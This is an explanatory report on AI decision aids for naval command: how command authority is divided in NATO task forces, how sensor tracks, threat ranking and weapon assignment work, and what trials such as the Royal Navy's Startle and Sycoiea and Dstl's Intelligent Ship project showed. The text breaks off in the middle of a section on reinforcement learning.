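# AI advice for naval commanders: tactical guidance and courses of action on a warship and in a NATO task force

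## Who decides what on a warship and in a task force

AI advice for naval commanders comes from software that takes in sensor data and reports about the forces around a ship or fleet and recommends what to do next. Some recommendations reach a single ship's crew within seconds of a radar contact, while others are whole plans that staff officers weigh for days before their commander accepts or rejects them. The Royal Navy tried the fast kind at sea in 2021, and the US Navy is bringing AI into its maritime operations centers, the headquarters from which fleet commanders direct their forces. An officer still makes each decision, and command arrangements that navies settled long before AI determine which officer that is.

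Command and control (C2) is the authority, people and systems by which a commander directs assigned forces. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Maritime Operations* (2025) splits command into authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority is the power to give orders. A commander can delegate parts of it but keeps overall responsibility, and subordinates are accountable for how they use the authority delegated to them.

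### The operations room

A crew fights its ship from the operations room, which US sailors call the combat information center. Operators there combine radar, sonar, camera and radio-intercept data into one tactical picture, which shows the current identities and movements of tracked objects around the force. Each radar mark gives only a contact's range and bearing, so operators use a series of marks to work out its course and speed and project where it will be in ten minutes if it does not turn. The US Navy fitted these rooms across its fleet during 1943, after its analysts had traced many of the previous year's losses to procedure and disorganization.

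The combat management system is the software that links the ship's sensors, operator displays and weapons. *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system* (Ponsford, 2018), a contractor's study for Canada's defence research agency, divides it into two parts. The C2 function processes sensor data and supports the commander's decisions, and the weapons control system supports the operation of the weapons. Together they deal with a target in six steps: find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the result. A failure at any step stops the process. Advice software helps mostly with the middle steps, where someone has to judge what a track is, how dangerous it is and which defence to use against it.

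Computers have helped with this for over sixty years. The Naval Tactical Data System, which the US Navy first used at sea in the early 1960s, stored tracks in digital computers and shared them between ships by radio. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, combined a powerful radar, decision software and missile control in one system. Early digital aids ran on if-then rules, and Ponsford points out that the designers of such rules must know the environment and the threat in advance.

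The commanding officer answers for the ship but cannot always be in the operations room, so a specially trained officer on watch directs the fight on the captain's behalf. In the Royal Navy this is the principal warfare officer; the US Navy's equivalent is the tactical action officer. The captain's orders set out what the watch officer may do alone, which in some circumstances includes releasing weapons. Supervisors for the air, surface and underwater pictures report to the watch officer, while another officer handles the ship from the bridge. Advice about an incoming missile will therefore often go to the watch officer rather than the captain.

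The captain and the watch officer both work under rules of engagement, the orders stating when and how force may be used. These rules can forbid the action that a program scores highest. They can also change during an operation, since a naval headquarters may request different ones as part of its planning, so any software that takes account of them needs the current set.

### Command of several ships

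For a mission, navies group ships and other units into a task force under one commander, and divide it into task groups, task units and task elements. At sea, the officer in tactical command carries out the mission and defends the force. This is either the senior eligible officer present or someone to whom the senior officer has delegated tactical command. NATO doctrine also allows a composite warfare commander for the defence, with five principal warfare commanders underneath: anti-air, antisurface, antisubmarine, strike and information. Coordinators manage assets that several commanders need, especially aircraft.

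The officer in tactical command normally serves under a maritime component commander, who runs the naval side of an operation that also involves armies and air forces. One person can hold both posts, or command the task force as well.

Operational control is the authority to deploy assigned forces and direct them for a particular mission or task, usually within limits of function, time or place. Its holder can keep tactical control or pass it to someone else. Tactical control is narrower and covers the detailed, usually local, direction of the movements a task requires. A country that lends NATO a frigate typically hands over operational control but keeps full command of the ship. It may also attach a national caveat, which limits how the multinational force may use the ship. NATO's examples are limits arising from rules of engagement or a government's reading of international law, and instructions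 to keep a national task group together.

Different warfare commanders may direct different weapons on the same ship, but only one may direct the ship's movements at any moment. If the antisubmarine commander wants a frigate ten miles further north and someone else holds tactical control of it, the order has to go through that person, and the officer in tactical command or the composite warfare commander settles any dispute. Software that recommends the move on antisubmarine grounds may therefore be advising someone who has no authority to order it. A useful system would have to store the command arrangements and update them as units join and leave.

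A task-force commander must choose whether to put the staff on a ship or ashore. On a ship, the staff is close to the captains who will carry out the plan, but has less room and poorer communications. NATO tells commanders to assume that a capable enemy will degrade or cut their links, and suggests that staff officers who need a telephone nearly all the time should work ashore. The same reasoning applies to planning software that runs on a distant server.

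### From mission to orders

NATO staffs plan in a fixed sequence of seven activities: initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, validation and comparison, the commander's decision, and plan development. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* lists nearly the same steps but names wargaming alongside analysis.

Planning starts when a higher commander issues a directive with a mission and initial guidance. The naval staff then works out what the mission requires, which actions are prohibited and what the staff has to assume. The commander uses this analysis to write the intent, a short statement of how he or she expects the forces to conduct the operation, usually including its purpose and objectives. The intent and the commander's planning guidance start the search for courses of action (COAs). A COA is a candidate plan for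 achieving the mission that states who does what, where, when and with what.

The staff draws up several courses of action and works through each one, asking what the opponent might do about it. Validating a plan at this stage mainly means checking whether it could work with the forces and time available. Engineers use "validation" differently, to mean showing that a system is good enough for its intended use. After the options are compared, the commander chooses one. The staff then expands it into a concept of operations and an operation plan, which the joint force commander normally approves. Ships receive general instructions in one standard message format and instructions for each kind of warfare in another. Later changes go out as fragmentary orders.

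Programs that generate options are therefore used at the third step, after people have decided what the mission means. If the intent is vague, a fast program will produce many plans for the wrong purpose. NATO wants operations to be "command-led, not staff- or process-led", and expects the commander to take part from initiation onwards.

### What a finished course of action contains

In an invented example, three merchant ships have to pass through a strait 120 nautical miles long, where armed boats have been harassing traffic. The task group has three frigates (A, B and C), each with a helicopter, and can call on one shore-based patrol aircraft. The passage takes ten hours at 12 knots. One course of action might read as follows.

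| Element | In the escort |
|---|---|
| Task and purpose | Bring three merchant ships through the strait by Thursday evening, so that ports beyond it receive fuel |
| Assumptions | The ships' masters agree to sail together; the weather allows helicopters to fly |
| Phases | Assemble outside the strait, transit, disperse |
| Tasks | A and B stay with the merchant ships; C searches ahead; the patrol aircraft watches the far exit |
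| Control | The task-group commander holds tactical control of all three frigates; the captain of A takes over if communications fail |
| Limits | Rules of engagement in force; a national caveat keeps C out of one state's territorial waters |
| Support and reserve | A tanker waits beyond the strait; one helicopter stays on deck at short notice |
| Decision point | If a merchant ship breaks down in the first half, all turn back; after that, B stays with her |
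| Main risk | With C ahead, only two frigates can defend the merchant ships |

A second course of action should be a different kind of plan from the first. For example, each frigate could patrol a stretch of the strait while the merchant ships pass through one at a time, or the group could wait a day for a fourth frigate. Moving ship C two miles to the left is only a variation on the first plan, although a program can list it as a new one.

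The merchant ships complicate planning because NATO's shipping centre relies on voluntary cooperation from commercial operators, and a naval commander gives the ships' masters advice and guidance. A plan that needs all three merchant ships to hold 15 knots in close formation may look excellent on a screen but prove unworkable at the first meeting with their masters.

Once the commander has chosen a course of action, each subordinate receives a mission statement that covers who, what, when, where and why, but seldom how. Under NATO's test, all the mission statements together should add up to the commander's whole scheme. If they do not, some part of it has no one assigned to it. In the escort, for example, someone has to be responsible for the far exit of the strait. Software could check these assignments well, but deciding whether two frigates are enough requires judgement about the opponent.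 NATO doctrine accepts that commanders will always have gaps in their knowledge of the opponent, particularly of its intent.

### Seconds, hours and days

A missile approaching the ship leaves the least time for a decision. Radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it rises above the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. With an antenna at 25 metres and a missile at 5, the distance is about 30 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that in 100 seconds, and one flying three times as fast takes 33. This is too little time to draft alternative plans, so the suitable form of advice is threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA), which ranks the threats and matches available defences to them. The advice goes to the watch officer or captain, or to the anti-air warfare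 commander when several ships share the defence.

Positioning ships and aircraft takes minutes to hours. A frigate at 20 knots needs half an hour to move ten miles, so it cannot correct a poor position after a missile appears. Useful advice on this timescale covers where to station the escorts, when to launch a helicopter, which sensors to switch on, and whether the merchant ships should turn. It should go to the officer in tactical command, the warfare commanders and the coordinators. Advice on both timescales is tactical guidance, which covers what a ship or group should do in the next seconds to hours.

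Courses of action are used mainly in task-force planning, where the commander and staff look days ahead. NATO divides the headquarters of a maritime component by time horizon. A plans branch handles the long term, a future operations cell handles the medium term, and a current operations cell manages execution and last-minute changes. Planners have time to question an assumption, ask the legal adviser, or form a red cell, a small team that plays the opponent. Their decisions also affect what each ship can do later. If Monday's plan sends frigate C ahead, the watch officer in ship A has one ship fewer to help against a missile on Thursday, however good the software in A's operations room is.

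### Advice and weapon release

A decision aid is software that recommends actions to a person, who then decides. Weapon-control software carries out a decision by computing where to aim, pointing the launcher and guiding the missile. In many configurations it holds fire until an operator gives the order, but in others the crew can let it fire without a further order. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for last-ditch defence, can search for, track and fire at targets on its own once the crew has switched it to automatic. Aegis has settings in which it engages contacts that meet criteria the crew entered beforehand. In these cases people still make a decision, but they make it earlier and about a class of targets.

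Advice and weapon control often run inside the same combat management system, so it is hard to tell from a product's name or brochure which one it provides. A function is part of weapon control if its output can reach the launcher without further human action; otherwise it is advice. For example, a threat ranking shown on a display is advice, but the same ranking becomes part of weapon control when it feeds an automatic firing mode. An error in the ranking can then send a missile at the wrong contact before anyone has looked.

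Some designs fall between the two and carry out a recommendation unless an officer cancels it. This resembles what naval officers call command by veto, in which a subordinate carries out a delegated, preplanned task without delay and the commander keeps the power to stop any particular action. But NATO doctrine requires the subordinate to understand the commander's intent, ask when in doubt, and answer afterwards for his or her actions, and software has no such duties. Against the faster missile, the officer would also have well under 33 seconds to read the recommendation, judge it and cancel it.

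## From sensor data to immediate advice for one ship

An officer with half a minute to cancel a recommendation has no time to check the work behind it, which starts with raw sensor returns and passes through several calculations, each relying on the one before. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into 28 functions, spread over the same six steps that Ponsford uses, from finding a target to assessing the result. A ship's crew and systems detect an object, classify and identify it, build a track, judge how urgent the threat is, choose a response, and check the rules of engagement before anyone issues an order. The sensor data can be uncertain, and any of the functions can add to that uncertainty.

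### From detections to a track

Suppose frigate A, escorting merchant ships through the strait, picks up a small boat 10 kilometres away. The radar registers a detection when an echo is stronger than a set threshold. Waves and birds also return echoes, so a low threshold produces many false detections, while a high one misses small boats.

To turn a series of detections into a track, the software predicts where the boat should be by the next sweep of the radar, looks for an echo near that point, and corrects its prediction. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which in its simplest form works like this:

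new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the average squared error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If R is three times P, K is one quarter, so a prediction of 10.0 kilometres and a measurement of 10.4 kilometres give a new estimate of 10.1 kilometres. The less accurate the measurement, the less the filter moves its estimate towards it.

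The filter can only help if the software has matched the echo to the right track. When two boats cross close together, the software may attach each boat's next echo to the other boat's track. Any identity the crew had already assigned then moves to the wrong boat, so a fishing boat may get the label of the armed boat beside it.

A track also becomes outdated when the radar stops receiving echoes from the boat. Software can keep moving the track along the last known course at the last known speed, but the boat may have turned. At 30 knots, a boat undetected for six minutes could be anywhere within three nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 28 square nautical miles. Unless the display shows the track's age or draws a growing circle around it, the symbol looks as reliable as one that the radar updated two seconds ago.

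Sensors can also disagree. The radar may show the boat on a bearing of 040 degrees while a radio-intercept receiver picks up a military radar on 043. That military radar is either on the boat or on a second vessel somewhere behind it. The software may wrongly merge the two reports and show a harmless boat as carrying a military radar, or wrongly keep them apart and show two vessels where there is one. According to Naval Technology's *Revisiting the intelligent ship*, conflicting sensors can delay and confuse a crew that already has too much data.

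Some position reports are false. Merchant ships broadcast their names, positions and courses by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and the receivers do not verify these messages. A crew can enter another ship's name, someone who interferes with satellite navigation can make a ship report the wrong position without its crew intending it, and a transmitter ashore can broadcast a ship that does not exist. Operators can compare the reports with the radar picture, but a mismatch may be innocent, because many small boats carry no AIS and an island can hide a real ship from the radar. Errors in a warship's own navigation can also make its reports wrong. If frigate A or B has an error in its own position, the two may report one boat at positions a mile apart, and the shared picture then shows two boats.

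### Identity and the base rate

Operators and software identify a contact from several clues, including its speed and route, its radio and radar emissions, and any reply to an electronic challenge. No clue is conclusive, and a contact that doesn't reply, for example, may be hostile or may have a broken transponder. A well-designed system therefore attaches a confidence level to each identification, and how to interpret that level depends heavily on how common hostile contacts are.

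In a hypothetical case, frigate A meets 2,000 small boats in a month, 20 of them hostile. A classifier flags 95 per cent of the hostile boats and clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged as hostile | Cleared as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile boats | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless boats | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 118 | 1,882 | 2,000 |

Only 19 of the 118 flagged boats are hostile, or 16 per cent. Five out of six alarms concern somebody going about ordinary business. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. With H for "hostile" and A for "alarm":

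P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / [P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)]

= 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

The classifier labels about 95 per cent of boats correctly, but a program that labelled every boat harmless would be correct for about 99 per cent and would miss every attack. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a classifier is. A commander also needs to know the share of hostile contacts it catches, the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, and an estimate of how many hostile contacts to expect.

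That last number changes with the situation. If war breaks out and 400 of the 2,000 boats are hostile, the same classifier flags 380 hostile boats and 80 harmless ones, so 83 per cent of its alarms are genuine. A confidence score tuned to peacetime traffic will be too low in war, and one tuned to wartime traffic will be too high on an ordinary patrol. The opponent can also change the numbers by making its boats behave like fishing boats.

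A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose the crew acts only when two classifiers agree, and each has the error rates above. Together they flag about 18 hostile boats and 5 harmless ones, which raises the share of alarms that are genuine from 16 to 78 per cent but misses one more attacker. If both classifiers react to high speed, however, they will flag the same harmless speedboats. In the extreme case the second always repeats the first, and only 16 per cent of alarms are genuine even though the display shows two sources in agreement.

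Misidentification has killed people even when AI was not involved, most notoriously in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard.

### Ranking threats and matching defences

Textbook methods of threat evaluation combine a contact's capability with signs of its intent. They rely mostly on its identity, speed, heading and how close it will come to the ship. If **r** is the contact's position relative to the ship and **v** is its relative velocity, the contact is closest after a time t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|², provided both hold course and speed.

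The ranking depends on which measure the designers choose. A boat six nautical miles away that is closing directly at 30 knots will reach the frigate in 12 minutes. Another boat, three miles away and moving at 20 knots relative to the frigate, is on course to pass two miles off in about seven minutes. The nearer boat ranks first by distance, but the farther one ranks first by predicted miss distance. Neither measure can be used to tell whether the nearer boat will turn towards the frigate at the last moment.

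For weapon assignment, operations researchers have a standard form of the problem, in which the aim is to minimise the expected value of the threats that survive:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ), subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ wⱼ for every j

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | One of the threats |
| j | One of the types of defence |
| Vᵢ | The value of threat i, usually the harm it would do if it got through |
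| pᵢⱼ | The probability that one defence of type j stops threat i |
| xᵢⱼ | The number of defences of type j assigned to threat i, a whole number |
| wⱼ | The number of defences of type j available |
| Σ, Π | Add up; multiply together |

The product is the probability that a threat survives everything assigned to it, assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose two threats have values of 10 and 6, and the ship has three identical interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of success. Assigning two interceptors to the first threat and one to the second leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. The opposite split leaves 3.5, and assigning all three to the first threat leaves 6.3.

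A computer solves this case instantly, but the number of combinations grows very fast. There are 10²⁰ ways to give each of twenty interceptors one of ten targets. Programs therefore often use quick approximations, such as assigning each interceptor in turn wherever it reduces the total most.

The formula treats every contact as a real threat. Multiplying each value by the probability that the contact is hostile is an obvious fix, but the program can still recommend firing at a contact that is probably harmless, because the objective includes no penalty for killing civilians. If the second contact is only 16 per cent likely to be hostile, its value falls from 6 to 0.96. The best allocation still uses two interceptors on the first threat and one on the second contact, with a total of 1.19 against 1.23 for using all three on the first. On a scale where the dangerous threat is worth 10, a penalty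 above about 0.07 for hitting a harmless contact is enough to change the recommendation. A designer could instead forbid any assignment until the identification meets the standard that the rules of engagement require. In either case, a person has to build the concern for civilians into the calculation.

The formula also ignores the defences that the ship will need later. It includes no penalty for firing an interceptor, so the best answer normally uses every one that could help. In the original example, holding back the third interceptor raises the expected loss from 2.7 to 4.8. But if another threat worth 10 may follow, with nothing else to stop it, saving the interceptor reduces the expected loss from that threat by 7 times the probability that the threat comes. Holding back is therefore better whenever that probability exceeds 30 per cent. More elaborate versions of the problem include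 several rounds of fire, but they need a forecast of the rest of the attack.

The assumption of independence can also be wrong. Two interceptors that rely on the same stale track may both miss because of it, and the calculated probability of success will then be too high.

The watch officer then sees a suggestion, typically a track, a proposed response and the time left. In the list of steps that Johnson and colleagues give, the check against the rules of engagement comes after the choice of a response. Software built in that order could recommend something forbidden and leave the officer a few seconds to find an alternative, so it makes more sense to remove forbidden responses before the calculation starts. The officer's options then depend on the level of automation, which ranges from advice that needs approval to action that goes ahead unless the officer vetoes it.

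### Startle and Sycoiea

The Royal Navy tried two such applications on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster in May 2021, during Formidable Shield, a NATO air and missile defence exercise off Scotland and Norway. More than 15 ships, 10 aircraft and about 3,300 people from ten nations took part in the exercise, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* (2021). The Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) led the work on the software.

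Startle, developed by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives operators live alerts and recommendations. Dstl had earlier awarded Roke a £1 million contract for it. IMechE's *Dstl funds artificial intelligence for future Royal Navy operations* explains that the design imitates the conditioned-fear response of mammals. An animal that has learned to connect a sound with danger reacts before it has worked out what made the sound. Similarly, Startle was meant to combine several sources of information, pick out a possible threat early, and cue other systems to confirm it. It was intended to support the principal warfare officer, according to UKAuthority's *First use of Startle technology to create situational awareness in evaluating threats*.

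Sycoiea, from CGI, handles the next stage, which is threat evaluation and weapon assignment. The government described its job as identifying the nearest threat and the best way to deal with it. The navy described a broader job that included weapon assignment for a whole force as well as for one ship. Neither account shows whether Dragon and Lancaster shared their defences during the trial. Scott's report for the defence publisher Janes, *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*, states that BAE Systems provided the computing environment that let both applications run alongside the ships' existing combat management systems.

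The Royal Navy's main claim in *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) was that Sycoiea lets operations room teams identify incoming missiles and advise on the best weapon faster than the most experienced operator could. A leading seaman aboard HMS Lancaster said that he had identified missile threats more quickly than usual and had even "outwit[ted] the operations room". Neither the navy nor the government published accuracy figures with these claims, such as a count of missed missiles, a false-alarm rate, or a comparison of the recommended weapons with the ones that experts would have chosen.

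The trial tested the software against live supersonic targets, which is harder than testing in a laboratory, and showed that it could run on two different classes of warship. But it would have been a weak test of false alarms, because everyone on a missile range during a live-fire exercise expects missiles and the organisers know what is in the air. In a busy strait, a much smaller share of contacts would be missiles. Scott reported that Dstl also wanted to gather live data to refine the applications, an aim that fits an experiment better than a finished product.

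Sycoiea reappeared in Dstl's Intelligent Ship project. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, April 2023) still called it a "research demonstrator". By then its developers had extended it from air threats to surface ships and submarines. It generated courses of action that an operator could accept or veto, depending on the automation mode. Less public information is available about Startle, which Cooke and Tate do not include among the programs they integrated. Neither application appears to have entered service, and no accuracy figures appear to have been published since.

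The Royal Navy's current combat management systems already include tools for the same job, threat evaluation and weapon assignment, according to DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation. A project to upgrade those systems, called RECODE (Real-time Combat System Open Data Enablers), will sustain more than 200 jobs at BAE Systems, as ASDNews reported in *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded* (2025). If the upgrade opens up the systems' data, as its name suggests, the navy should find it easier to add applications such as Sycoiea later.

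### When several programs disagree

A warship may eventually have one program to advise on missiles, another on navigation and a third on engines. Dstl's three-phase Intelligent Ship project looked at what happens when such programs make conflicting recommendations. During the second phase, which ended in March 2022, contractors connected ten software agents and Sycoiea through a shared network in a simulated operations room. Each agent was a program that handled one area of work and made recommendations about it. TacNav planned safe routes under the international collision rules, ACE managed power and propulsion, IBIS set priorities for repairing damage, and Red Mirror predicted what the opponent would do next.

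Such agents can give conflicting advice even when they have the same facts. Sycoiea might recommend a turn to port to give a weapon a clear line of fire, while TacNav recommends a turn to starboard to avoid a tanker. ACE may have too little power available for either turn at full speed. The project had no central source of mission priorities, and Cooke and Tate report that some agents inferred them from the command aim or the ship's damage. Two agents could therefore pursue different goals even when both were working correctly.

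The project added another agent, CIAO, to compare conflicting recommendations and advise the operator which to follow. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the second phase, CIAO arbitrated between Sycoiea and TacNav. Most other areas had only one agent each, so the team could not compare rival recommendations there. The evaluations concentrated on usability, and the published results include no measure of how good CIAO's choices were.

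In the third phase the team turned to air defence and compared four ways of settling conflicts. Tate and Cooke (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, describe them as follows:

- Fixed rules, which experts write in advance and which always give the same answer in the same circumstances.
- Optimisation, which searches for the option with the best score on a stated objective.
- Reinforcement learning, as in CIAO.
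- Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with new observations.

The team judged each method by how fast the decision had to be, how complex it was, and how much explanation it needed. An officer can easily follow a fixed rule, but someone has to foresee the conflict and write the rule. Optimisation needs a common scale to compare the risk of a collision with a missed shot. Reinforcement learning depends on its training scenarios, and Tate and Cooke point out that ships rarely meet the serious threats that such a program would need to learn from. A Bayesian arbitrator can handle uncertain data directly, but its answers depend on the priors, just as the chance that an alarm is real depends on the base rate.

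They also proposed arbitrators at several levels. One could settle a disagreement between two navigation agents, and a higher one could rank the remaining options by the power they require. This keeps each decision small, but it works only if the lower arbitrator passes on more than its preferred option. If it discards a slow route in favour of a fast one, and the ship lacks the power for the fast one, the higher arbitrator has no feasible route to choose. The highest level would therefore need to manage the arbitrators below it as well.

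In the second phase, Royal Navy advisers played the captain, warfare officers, bridge officer and engineer in a scenario about a blockaded strait, using the English Channel in place of the real location. In some runs the operators carried information between stand-alone agents, and in others the agents exchanged it directly. Tate, Purvis and colleagues (2022), in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, found that connecting the agents made operators feel less hurried, and perhaps less mentally burdened, especially in air defence and damage control. But it also seemed to reduce their situational awareness during planning and transit, and to lower their trust in the system.

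These findings come from five runs in the final evaluation, with few operators and little training. The connected runs came first, so the operators had more practice by the time they used the stand-alone agents. That alone might explain why their awareness improved. Still, the operators' behaviour showed part of the problem. In the first two evaluations, they kept asking each other aloud whether the system was carrying out its tasks. The contractors built a dashboard to show this, but in the final evaluation the servers could not run it alongside the agents. Operators also lost trust and awareness when they could not tell whether an agent had no recommendation or was still calculating one. In its *Intelligent Ship Phase 3 pre launch event clarifications*, the UK government acknowledged that operators needed to know more about what the automation was doing and why.

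Another experiment tested how predictable the advice was. A program called Blue Mirror forecast the simulated ship's changes of course using only what an opponent could observe, and was right 50 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on how precise the forecast had to be. A ship that obeys the collision rules should be predictable to merchant traffic, but in battle that predictability helps the enemy.

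All these trials used simulated data, so they largely lacked the stale tracks and false positions that cause problems on a real ship. Even so, the agents' developers had recorded time, heading and position in different ways, and the network had to correct or fill in faulty entries. Tate and Cooke concluded at the end of the project that they knew little about how poor data would affect such a system. The Ministry of Defence expects to use the findings in designing future systems, including its planned Future Air Dominance System, according to the UK government's *The Intelligent Ship competition document*.

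### The US Navy's Integrated Combat System

The US Navy wants to put decision aids into the Integrated Combat System, a common software suite for its surface ships. Its ship types have traditionally had separate combat systems, each with software tied to its own hardware, so the navy paid for similar engineering several times. *PEO IWS X Program Overview and ICS Development* (Moore, 2022) set out the plan to replace these systems with shared requirements, hardware and software.

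The US Navy wants more than cheaper updates. In February 2023 Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then its director of surface warfare, described ships whose combat systems would together agree on the best course of action, based on each ship's position and remaining munitions. Decision aids would help people make the rapid choices this requires. The system was still a concept at the time, according to *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023). Counting the munitions of several ships would ease one weakness of the single-ship calculation, because a frigate could save an interceptor when another ship could fire instead. But every ship's advice would then depend on the accuracy of the shared picture.

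Later that year the navy chose Lockheed Martin to engineer and integrate the system. The contract could be worth $1.05 billion and run to 2030, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin Advances Navy Combat Architecture With First ICS-Enabled Baseline Delivery*. ASDNews' *US Navy Selects LM to Develop Integrated Combat System* (2023) quoted a company vice president who promised tools that would let decision-makers "determine a course of action".

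Lockheed Martin (2026) announced the delivery of the first version on 28 May 2026, with updates and certifications to follow every six months. Taylor (2026), in *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin*, reported that this version contains a redesigned display, a platform for running software in separate containers, and unspecified "additional operational capabilities". The list does not mention a decision aid. The containers should make it simpler to add one, but public sources do not show that any of the aids Pyle described is working at sea, or how good its advice would be.

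Work on the earlier stages has moved faster. In *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), Lockheed Martin claims that Aegis now learns from each mission to separate genuine threats from false alarms, and that this kind of learning used to take weeks or months. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reported that the navy is also deploying a Data Edge Collection Kit, which ships use to collect data at sea and retrain their AI models. Fresh data should help the models handle local traffic and weather. However, routine patrols supply thousands of harmless contacts and very few attacks, so a classifier trained on them learns much more about false alarms than about missed threats. Each retraining also changes the rates of both errors, and the crew would need the new rates to judge how far to trust an alarm.

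*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still seeking AI that could reduce confusion in missile defence.

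## Courses of action found by search and simulation

A staff planning days ahead has time to compare whole plans, but it can examine only a few by hand. A computer can score many thousands once someone has defined what a plan may contain and what makes one good. It can search the possible plans directly. It can also train software by trial and error in a simulator, and the staff can then derive a plan from how that software behaves.

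### Searching through possible plans

In the escort through the strait, suppose each of the three frigates can take one of four stations in any hour: beside the merchant ships, ahead of them, at the far exit, or in reserve. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements for one hour. If the arrangement can change every hour, there are 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible plans for the ten hours.

Constraints reduce this number. If the far exit lies in the territorial waters that frigate C must avoid, 48 arrangements remain for each hour. If at least one frigate must also stay with the merchant ships at all times, 30 remain, and the ten-hour total falls to about 6 × 10¹⁴. Many of those plans are still impossible, because a frigate at 20 knots needs six hours to run the length of the strait. Constraints stop the program from showing the commander forbidden plans, but a mistake in one of them is hard to notice.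 If a clerk enters the caveat against frigate B by mistake, the program removes good plans and the display does not show that they are missing.

The program also needs an objective, a formula for scoring plans. Suppose it is the expected number of merchant ships that arrive. A common exact method, branch and bound, builds a plan hour by hour and at each stage calculates the best score that any completion could reach. If the program already has a complete plan that scores 2.7, and no completion of a partial plan could score more than 2.6, it drops the partial plan and every plan that begins with it. Dropping a partial plan after the second hour removes 30⁸ plans, about 656 billion.

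Exact methods find the best plan under the model they are given. When they take too long, programs instead start with a reasonable plan, change one piece at a time, and keep any change that raises the score. This search can stop at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves even though a very different plan would score higher.

A search also tends to fill the top of its list with variations on one plan. A designer can require each new option to differ from the earlier ones, for example in at least ten of the 30 hourly assignments. The commander then sees real alternatives, though with slightly lower scores.

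Courses of action are harder to score when ships carry out several missions at once, because how well a ship does each one depends on the mix. Missions also depend on one another. Sending ship B after a submarine may be worth a great deal while ship A protects it from air attack, and nothing if A leaves. A program therefore cannot score each assignment separately and add up the results. *Considerations for Cross Domain/Mission Resource Allocation and Replanning* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2022), from the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, examines this problem. It sketches a decision aid and works through three settings: a road convoy, army helicopters, and a carrier strike group. The aid is also meant to replan during an operation, when a weapon or ship needed now may be needed again later.

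### An opponent who also chooses

The crews of the armed boats will choose where to attack, perhaps after watching what the escort does, but the search so far has not accounted for those choices. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The table below uses invented figures for the probability that all three merchant ships get through.

| | Boats wait ahead | Boats come from behind |
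|---|---|---|
| C searches ahead | 90% | 60% |
| C stays with the merchant ships | 70% | 80% |

If the opponent always chooses the most damaging reply, keeping C close is the better single plan, because its chance of success never falls below 70 per cent. Choosing between the plans at random can do slightly better. Let p be the probability that C goes ahead. The chance of success is 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) if the boats wait ahead and 0.6p + 0.8(1 − p) if they come from behind. These are equal, at 75 per cent, when p is one quarter. The opponent cannot lower the escort's chance of success below that figure, even if it knows the odds, as long as it doesn't know which plan was chosen.

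The calculation puts a value on being unpredictable, though few commanders would decide where to send a frigate by drawing lots. The result can also be compared with a forecast. If intelligence officers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the boats will wait ahead, sending C ahead succeeds 84 per cent of the time and keeping it close 72 per cent. If the officers are wrong, the chance of success may fall to 60 per cent. The commander should decide whether to trust the forecast or guard against the worst case, but that choice is already built into a program that shows only a single score.

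Some usual assumptions of game theory also need checking. One is that the commander is indifferent to risk. If plans are scored by the expected number of ships saved, a plan certain to save two of three ships scores 2.0, while a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of saving all three and a 30 per cent chance of losing all three scores 2.1, so a risk-neutral program recommends the gamble. Another assumption is that one side's loss is the other's gain. The people who send the boats may want publicity without a war, in which case both sides prefer some outcomes to a battle.

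*Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes three uses for programs that play out naval engagements automatically. They could act as referee or opponent in a staff's table-top wargame, help planners develop courses of action without time pressure, or advise tactical commanders in real time. The real-time version would consider not only the immediate result of a move but also the enemy's reply, the reply to that, and so on. The number of possible sequences rises quickly. If each side moves three times and has 30 options per move, there are 30⁶, or 729 million. The program must then stop the search early or sample only some of the sequences, and either way it needs to estimate how good a position is without playing it to the end.

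The study produced requirements and conceptual designs and recommended further research. It is a good guide to what such aids would need, but it includes no measurements of how well they perform.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the Intelligent Ship project's arbitrator CIAO, trains software, called an agent, by having it act many times in a simulated world. It does this without listing the possible plans.

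| Term | Meaning | In the escort |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation at one moment | Positions and speeds of all ships and boats, ammunition left |
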